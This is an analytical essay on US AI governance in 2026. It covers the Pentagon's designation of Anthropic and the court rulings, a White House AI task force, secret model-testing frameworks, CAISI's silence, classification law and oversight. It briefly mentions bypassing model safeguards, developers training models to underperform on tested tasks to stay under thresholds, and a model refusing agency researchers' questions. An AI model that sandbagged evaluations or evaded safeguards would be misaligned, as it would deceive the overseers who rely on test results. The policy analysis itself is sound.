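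The dispute involved an alleged way to bypass the models' safeguards. If the bypass was real and serious, the government had a strong reason to act before explaining itself. A foreign intelligence service could use a model to find flaws in American networks within hours, and withdrawing access afterwards would not erase what the service had learned. Publishing a detailed explanation might also have taught others how to bypass the safeguards.

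But nationality is an odd way to limit this danger, because an American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign spy. A rule about safeguards would have fitted the problem better. Officials may have chosen a rule about foreigners because export law was the power they had.

Anthropic held that any power to block models should rest on a transparent statutory process. Such a process would suit Anthropic, which lost nearly three weeks of sales of both models, but its position also accepts that the government may sometimes need to block one. Scientists at the international dialogues in Beijing in 2024 had asked governments to develop ways to stop the distribution of dangerous models. The US government showed that it could stop distribution quickly, but it left the decision to export control officials, whereas the scientists had wanted developers to show independent experts that their systems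 were safe.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

By then Anthropic was in court with the government over a more bitter dispute. The main account of how it began is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out facts neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

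Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

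On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

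Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the company's selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

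| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The government won, two to one |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | No violation |
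| Due process | The government owed Anthropic a fair process first | No violation |

Judge Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, finished after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after deployment, but later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticized them in the press.

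According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court majority held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that courts should resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The judges accepted his fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and lead to deaths. They cited, among other evidence, an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had discussed a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that anyone there suspected malice.

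Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. By that reasoning, any developer of a model the Pentagon uses could be a supply-chain risk. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so contractors that use Claude in their Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the administration urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Judge Lin did rule for Anthropic on the wider ban on doing business with the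 company.

### Contract dispute or securitization

The government's supporters see a dispute about who commands the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully. He agrees with Judge Lin that courts must be able to review national security claims, and that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business. But he thinks a supplier creates real uncertainty if the military depends on its product but the supplier still controls which lawful operations may use it.

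This is a good argument for the Pentagon to switch suppliers. Judge Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The argument is much weaker as a reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

Several facts suggest that officials did not believe Anthropic was a threat. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security. Right after it, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the appeals court that the reasons had come after the conclusion.

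Securitization theory does not require the speaker to believe the claim, however. Trump and Hegseth made a securitizing move when they named a threat to soldiers' lives and the nation's security during a contract dispute and demanded measures that such a dispute would not ordinarily allow. One court formally supported the move and another did not. It succeeded in keeping Anthropic out of the Pentagon's own supply chain but failed, at least in Judge Lin's court, to justify cutting the company off from everyone who works with the military.

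Trump and Hegseth also described a different threat. They claimed that a company endangered the nation by placing safety restrictions on its AI, whereas the extinction statement warned that AI endangered humanity. Nothing suggests that AI safety advocacy caused this, except that Amodei's public criticism annoyed officials. The case does support Wæver's warning that once officials can settle an argument by calling it a security matter, they can do so for their own ends. The former officials feared that other developers would now hesitate to set safeguards the Pentagon might dislike.

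### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes Clayton as a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate had confirmed him as intelligence chief only in July.

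Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael had negotiated with Amodei over Claude and written the memorandum that justified the designation. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump named nobody from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

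The group's formal powers look modest, but its members don't need new powers to be influential, since between them they oversee intelligence, consumer protection, military research and financial sanctions. The group coordinates federal agencies and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to recommend what part the government should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It is also reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and failures, and what they could do about them with their existing powers. Trump told it to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies.

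The day before the announcement, Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the other risks. Futerman had warned that officials who think this way come to treat any delay as a danger. Clayton has made American leadership the condition for managing risk, but he has not shown that he would reject every safety measure that causes delay.

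By early December the group had few public results. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls and "aim" to have a committee of each company's board meet to review compliance. The controls should include monitoring whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Such monitoring is closer to the loss of control that concerns safety advocates than Lutnick's 2025 list for CAISI was, although the companies still oversee their own compliance.

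So far Clayton's group seems to coordinate other agencies more than it directs them, and those agencies have kept their own roles. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, explains that the Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November to coordinate prosecutions and represent the department in dealings with Clayton's group. In early December AI companies told the government about discoveries that could weaken some of the encryption now in use. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director responded with a joint statement, and the NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to replace their encryption quickly, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Clayton's group repeated the government's assessment that there was no immediate and widespread danger.

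### What the companies gained

Developers on good terms with the government have gained a fair amount. Executive Order 14409 gives them a say in who gets early access to covered models, and Ropes & Gray expects this could create a privileged tier of firms that get the newest systems first. The developers also get a clearinghouse that shares information about software flaws, and a promise that Section 3 will not become a licence requirement.

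The White House accord lets AI companies choose their own auditors and set up their own internal controls. For an executive who expects some kind of oversight, this is about the lightest kind available. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the accord together with Trump's support for building data centres quickly, which the companies badly want.

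Companies also earn money from security work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never ask for a veto. Excluding Anthropic left more of the work to those suppliers, which gives its competitors a reason to keep quiet about safety restrictions. Even so, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Participation has drawbacks for the companies too. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about how they design, train and test their models. Ropes & Gray warns of risks to trade secrets and thinks foreign developers may hesitate to send models to an American intelligence agency. The companies have accepted these drawbacks in return for influence and access. Anthropic had both, with a top-secret clearance, a large contract and a chief executive who had long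 urged the government to take AI seriously as a danger, but neither protected it when officials turned against it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers and safety groups, whom they collectively call "AI technologists", have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They accuse both of using talk of an arms race and existential risk to make lower safety standards acceptable, especially in military systems.

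Their model of how society should make decisions about risk comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent the formal analysis of nuclear risk. In Starr's model, experts estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, and society then decides how much of it to tolerate in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. He thought the expert's job in a democracy ends with the estimate, and he saw experts making the final decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

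Khlaaf and West say that nobody else has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so the companies have decided it themselves. Their main evidence is a change in the meaning of technical words, which they call "safety revisionism". In older safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set outside the safety case. For example, engineers may require a protective system to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West find that AI companies use safety cases both to set the target and to argue that they have met it, and that the targets are phrases such as "large-scale catastrophe", without numbers.

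They also object to treating tests of a model's general capabilities as evidence that it is safe. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against the requirements for its use, rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can safely help choose military targets.

The criticism of vague targets is persuasive, and the companies' voluntary frameworks best illustrate what Khlaaf and West describe. Their argument applies less well to the wider safety movement. The scientists who met in Venice wanted safety cases to be quantitative, and those who met in Beijing wanted governments to enforce red lines. Both groups wanted someone else to make the final decision, although experts would have had great influence over it. Khlaaf and West also treat developers and safety groups as having much the same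 interests, which is hard to reconcile with the campaigns for a pause that developers ignored.

Khlaaf and West wrote before the government had seriously challenged a developer, so the events of 2026 are a harder test of their argument. Anthropic decided that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were safe enough to offer to customers, and the government overruled it within the month. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director, not a company, decides when a model's cyber capabilities are dangerous enough to call for special handling. Neither would have been possible if AI companies had fully taken over decisions about risk. The companies seem to keep their authority only while the government has no strong wish to use its own.

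The Pentagon dispute also fits poorly with Khlaaf and West's argument. They accuse technologists of lowering safety standards to speed up military use of AI, but here the developer said its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and the military wanted fewer restrictions. Khlaaf and West would largely agree with Amodei about the engineering, since they consider such models unfit for most military tasks. But like Blanche and Thayer, they think a private company should not set the limits. Hegseth wanted to replace the company's judgment with permission for any lawful use, whereas Khlaaf and West want public standards for how often a weapon may fail and whom it may endanger.

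Their deeper complaint still holds despite these cases. Starr wanted elected representatives and regulators to decide publicly how much risk people should bear. In 2026, officials working for the president took over a decision from Anthropic, although no legislature or public inquiry had first settled what level of risk was acceptable.

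## What becomes secret

Since June 2026, the US government has published almost nothing about its tests of frontier models. Only part of what it withholds is classified. The rest is secret for other reasons, and officials could release some of it at any time.

### How information becomes classified

Most classified information in the United States is secret because an official decided that it should be. An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 sets most of the rules. It lets the president, the vice president, agency heads and designated officials classify information, but only if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls it. The information must fall under one of eight headings, such as intelligence methods or the weaknesses of systems important to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Information is "confidential"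 if disclosure would cause damage, "secret" if the damage would be serious and "top secret" if it would be exceptionally grave.

Far more people can extend a classification than can make one. An analyst who summarizes a secret report has to mark the summary secret too, and agencies write guides that tell their staff what to classify. If a guide listed cyber test results as secret, staff would have to mark the results secret for every model the agency tested afterwards, without anyone deciding whether a particular result was dangerous.

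A person can read classified information only if they have a security clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know that particular information. With few exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance.

The official who classifies something also sets a date for its release, usually within ten years and at most 25. Agencies can release it sooner, and anyone can ask them to review it. Even ten years is very long in AI, since nobody had built a modern large language model ten years before Executive Order 14409. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but an outsider who can't see the information will struggle to show that an official broke this rule.

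Three other kinds of information are also hard to get, and people often confuse them with classified information:

| Kind of information | What keeps it from the public | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | An official's decision, or a guide based on one | People with a clearance and a need to know |
| Company secret | The company's precautions, contracts and trade-secret law | Anyone the company chooses |
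| Export-controlled | A rule restricting who may receive a technology | Generally Americans, permanent residents and foreigners with a licence |
| Unpublished | Nobody has released it | Anyone the holder chooses |

If an Anthropic engineer finds a way around a model's safeguards, her notes are a company secret. If an NSA tester finds the same flaw, his report may be classified, but that doesn't make her notes classified. Export rules might prevent her from sending the notes to a colleague abroad, though the rules generally stop applying once the information is lawfully published.

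### The framework the White House withheld

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the voluntary review framework was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that only participating companies would get the details. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

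At this point the framework seems to have been unpublished but not classified. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to create a "classified benchmarking process" but does not call the framework classified. Constantin also reported that the tests and thresholds were secret but the framework was unclassified. In September, a White House spokesperson defended the silence, saying, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

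By the end of October the government was giving national security as a reason. The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued for it, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold all 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small AI news site, describes the office's list of what those pages contain:

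- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The grounds for withholding it are national security, a law on sharing cyber information, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government says covers the framework's legal authority. It withheld this as internal deliberation or legal advice.
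- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The grounds are national security, the same cyber law and commercial confidentiality.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. That month the White House science office released 132 pages but blacked out nearly all of them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found little in the release beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows the first pages.

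Officials may have classified the framework after August. Obama's order allows this even after someone has requested a document, provided that a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. Or the framework may have contained some classified passages all along, and the earlier statements were imprecise. One would then expect officials to release the rest, but their letter says that no part of the 60 pages can be released separately and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

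Leaks about the framework make such damage harder to believe. Sources told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but gives no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Such a loose definition would not help an attacker much. They also said the framework excludes open models. This exclusion matters to the scientists who want open-weight releases delayed, but the public learned of it only through a leak.

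### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. Its 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek named the models it compared and gave their scores on 19 benchmarks. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. The article, which appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

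Later reporting leaves little doubt that CAISI stopped publishing. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that CAISI was still testing models but that the administration had stopped its reports. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Someone probably ordered it to stop, but that claim rests on unnamed officials, and Transformer may have been repeating the *Journal*.

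Publication was supposed to pause only while agencies carried out the order, but it had not resumed five months later. This fits Balzacq and colleagues' argument that exceptional arrangements change the institutions that adopt them. Some officials told the *Journal* they saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. If they were right, secrecy served both national security and one side in a contest between agencies.

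CAISI had already become less visible in May, when the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website within a week of announcing them (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The *Journal*'s sources said the White House had ordered the removal while it finished the executive order.

British findings about the same companies' models continued to appear. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute is much better funded and may have found more, so this doesn't prove that anyone suppressed CAISI's work. But these disclosures suggest that governments can let companies publish some findings about very capable models without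 revealing too much.

### What is public by December 2026

| Item | Why the public cannot see it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Classified under the executive order | That they measure cyber capabilities |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Constantin | A leaked definition without any numbers |
| Results | CAISI is not publishing; the NSA's results are probably classified | Companies' own reports, with some British findings |
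| Review framework | Withheld, partly on national security grounds | The outline in the executive order, and leaks |
| List of approved organizations | Withheld on grounds of national security and commercial confidentiality | A rough estimate of its length |
| Fact that a review took place | Nobody has to disclose it | What companies choose to say |

A few outsiders may know more, because the order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that many companies in the industry don't know which models are covered or who the trusted partners are.

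The list of approved organizations determines who can use the most capable models first. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of organizations on it at roughly 100 in early August and noted that the government had published no criteria for joining. The withheld emails start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished writing the procedure for doing so.

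The government says the approved partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes. It has a reasonable case for protecting the names, because competitors would like to see a company's customer list, and a hacker seeking access to a restricted model could look for the approved organization with the weakest security. Neither reason applies to the criteria for approving partners.

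The order also doesn't require anyone to announce a review. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but another developer could stay silent. Intelligence agencies can sometimes refuse to say whether records exist. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *DC Circuit issues two notable FOIA decisions* describes a 2021 ruling that let the NSA and three other agencies do this with records about threats to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The agencies could hardly refuse to say whether any records of the AI process exist, because the government's list of withheld records mentions partners cleared to use a covered model.

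### Why secrecy can be justified

A developer that knows the test questions can train a model on them. It may also do so by accident if the questions appear in the web text it uses for training. The model's score then partly measures memory. A developer that knows the exact threshold could also aim for a score just below it, or train the model to do badly on the tested tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. Schools keep exam questions secret for much the same reason, although they often release them after the exam.

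Publishing a weakness can also help someone exploit it. If testers describe how they bypassed a model's safeguards, readers can copy them until the developer fixes the flaw. Criminals could learn which model to use from a report that it is unusually good at attacking a certain type of industrial equipment. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticizes the framework's secrecy but agrees that evaluations shouldn't reveal information useful for a cyberattack. It proposes withholding only that information and publishing the definitions and criteria.

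Safety researchers have often withheld dangerous details themselves. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and its partners removed material they considered too sensitive before publishing a set of questions that test models for knowledge useful in making weapons. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public followed similar reasoning. People who support such decisions can't object to all secrecy, but they can ask for limits on it. Secrecy was limited in the first two cases, since OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and researchers could use the remaining weapons questions to test their own models.

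These reasons mostly justify keeping particular facts secret for a limited time. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A test question is useful only while it is secret, but the government could publish the question after retiring it. It is harder to find such a reason for hiding how long a review lasts or what a developer can do about an unfavourable decision.

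A Semafor columnist offers a different defence, arguing that the government has little to hide yet. He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. He argues that nobody can certify a frontier model as safe today, and that companies know more about AI safety than the government does. In his view, the reviews are really meant to give officials a head start on new capabilities, especially for cyberattack and defence, and a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

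This is plausible, and a framework of only seven pages fits it quite well. But it is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that releasing those pages could do grave damage, since publishing them should do little harm if they contain little. If their main purpose is to give officials early knowledge of useful cyber tools, the public should probably not be much reassured when a model passes through the process.

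Semafor also concedes that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. Securitization theory helps explain the difference. Intelligence agencies routinely do classified cyber research, but a secret procedure for reviewing commercial products is unusual, and officials defend it by appealing to national security. By the Copenhagen School's standard, it is an extraordinary measure, though a fairly mild one as long as companies can refuse to take part.

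### What secrecy costs safety research

To check a test result, another researcher needs the questions, the model version and the testing procedure, because small changes in any of these can alter the score. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a recent paper on evaluating AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent made the booking, so it can pass despite a huge mistake along the way. Outsiders can find this sort of flaw in a published test, but if a classified test has one, only people with clearances can find it, and they may be few and busy.

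Clearance rules also exclude most foreigners. Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, would not ordinarily qualify, and neither would many of the foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies. The US can share secrets with cleared officials in allied governments, but this does little to give academics in Toronto or Berlin access, and it gives none to the Chinese scientists who helped write the Beijing red lines.

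Some of these drawbacks are well documented for AI. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so nobody outside the government can repeat its latest tests or use them to check a developer's claims. Researchers and US allies outside the framework cannot see how officials apply it. Foreign researchers also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though through export controls rather than classification.

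Other harms are inferences from how science normally works. No public evidence shows that a secret AI test gave a wrong result, that a lack of reviewers made one worse, or that a foreign researcher would have caught a particular mistake. Homeland Security Newswire warns that evaluators might overlook a serious flaw, or approve a company because of its political connections, but it presents these as suspicions that secrecy allows. The lack of known errors isn't very reassuring, since secrecy would hide them, but critics should still not treat the errors as established.

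Company secrecy was a problem before government secrecy added to it. Developers rarely publish their training data or full methods, and the Associated Press notes that they can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using those evaluators. A government tester with access to an unreleased model could make up for some of this secrecy by publishing independent findings. Safety research therefore loses more when CAISI doesn't publish its findings than it would if companies were open.

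### Information that is secret from the start

American law has a much stricter form of secrecy for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission, created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. A 1954 law let private companies into nuclear power but kept the category.

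Restricted data is called "born secret" because it is secret until an official releases it, whereas ordinary government information is unclassified until an official classifies it. Restricted data has no fixed release date. The government reads the law as applying even to a design that a private citizen works out at home from library books.

The government tested that reading in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to secret documents. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate over nuclear weapons. The magazine sent part of the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the material contained restricted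 data, and the government sued to stop publication.

Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let just anyone build one. If he wrongly allowed publication and nuclear war followed, he wrote, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". The case is a very clear example of securitization because officials claimed a threat to survival, and a judge who could have refused accepted the claim and suspended a normal constitutional protection.

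A researcher working for the defence then found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out much of the same design in a letter, which a Madison newspaper printed on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Because the case ended there, no higher court decided whether a law can make a citizen's own ideas secret.

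Readers could also infer from the lawsuit that Morland was roughly right, since the government would have had little reason to suppress a mistaken account. Similarly, if AI officials publicly forbid a researcher to describe a way around a model's safeguards, they confirm that the method works. Other people may also find it independently, as Hansen did, and more easily if they can use the model themselves.

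AI differs from nuclear weapons mainly in who creates the information. In 1946 the US government owned nearly everything that mattered in atomic energy, whereas private companies now design, train and sell the most capable AI models. Congress has not created a "restricted data" category for AI, and Obama's order does not cover research that a company does for itself. The government can still restrict some of that research through contracts, export controls and secrecy orders on patent applications. If it took over AI development, as Aschenbrenner expected, it could classify much more, because it would then own the research.

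Congress could let the government classify private AI research without a takeover, as the nuclear law does for private nuclear research. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the law to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. A similar law for AI could apply to university researchers and to people who study models whose weights anyone can download.

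Nuclear and AI secrets also differ in how easily they can be used and how long they stay dangerous. Someone who knows how a hydrogen bomb works still needs rare materials and a large industrial programme, while someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers. Protecting the weights is therefore more urgent than protecting most ideas about AI. A bomb design stays dangerous for decades, but a particular software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has fixed it, which may take weeks or months.

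Under current law, classification applies most directly to what the government learns about AI models and least to what companies know about building them. A developer can keep working on a more capable model with its own unclassified methods, while most researchers who study the dangers of the previous model cannot see the government's evidence about it.

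## Whether public oversight weakens

Secrecy about AI tests would matter less if people outside the government could still find and correct officials' mistakes. To do that, they need information about a decision, a right to have their objections heard, and the power to change the decision.

A dispute over NSA surveillance shows how oversight by the courts can depend on public disclosure. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one of the agency's surveillance programmes because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the NSA had collected their messages. That June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret order that required part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it had standing to sue over this second programme. In 2015 an appeals court ruled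 that the law had never authorized the programme, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection of call records.

### What the public could see before 2026

Before 2026 the American public had little information about frontier models and almost no power over them. Companies mostly chose what to disclose. Google promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing any safety documentation. When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, the company told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

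Officials knew somewhat more than the public. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, until Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). But nobody had to publish that data. The 2024 testing agreements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests either.

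CAISI has been silent since June 2026, so the public has lost a small source of information that officials were never obliged to provide. Public access to information used to depend mainly on the companies' goodwill and now also depends on that of officials.

### What a security label does to Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, though their aides need one. But officials can choose to brief only the intelligence and armed services committees, leaving out the committees that normally oversee a civilian body such as NIST. On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI testing for all senators, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A senator who hears something alarming in such a briefing can't explain it to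 voters without risking punishment by the Senate, which makes it hard to build support for a new law.

Party control of Congress probably affects oversight more than classification does. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually decides when. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members, including the senior members of the minority party, have no authority of their own to conduct oversight. An agency can therefore ignore a letter from five Democratic senators, whether or not the letter concerns classified matters.

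The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and the inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, employ people with security clearances, so classification alone does not block their access. Other rules can. GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit by the department's inspector general to protect national security, though Congress must then be told. White House offices such as the Office of the National Cyber Director have no inspector general of their own.

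The last of these may soon matter for CAISI. In October a White House official said that three of its senior staff would move to the White House and report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. If the three take their work with them, the Commerce Department's inspector general will probably find that work harder to examine. The Associated Press found critics who feared the White House would alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, and others who thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money.

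This check had already weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, more than a year before he signed Executive Order 14409.

### Courts and requests for records

American judges can read classified evidence, but they tend to defer to officials about what it means. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally second-guess decisions to deny security clearances. This deference can vary, however. In the two rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, only the appeals court deferred. The label improved the government's chances of winning but did not guarantee it.

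The state secrets privilege is more drastic, because it removes evidence from a case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, after three widows sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber that was carrying secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the men killed found the declassified report, which contained a lot about poor maintenance and very little about the secret equipment.

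The state secrets privilege requires a formal claim by the head of a department, who must first consider the matter personally. The judge may dismiss a case that can't proceed fairly without the privileged evidence. A developer that challenged the NSA's judgment of its model might have its case dismissed for this reason, since the evidence would be the classified tests. Neither of the Anthropic rulings was based on the privilege, so its effect on AI cases is still a prediction.

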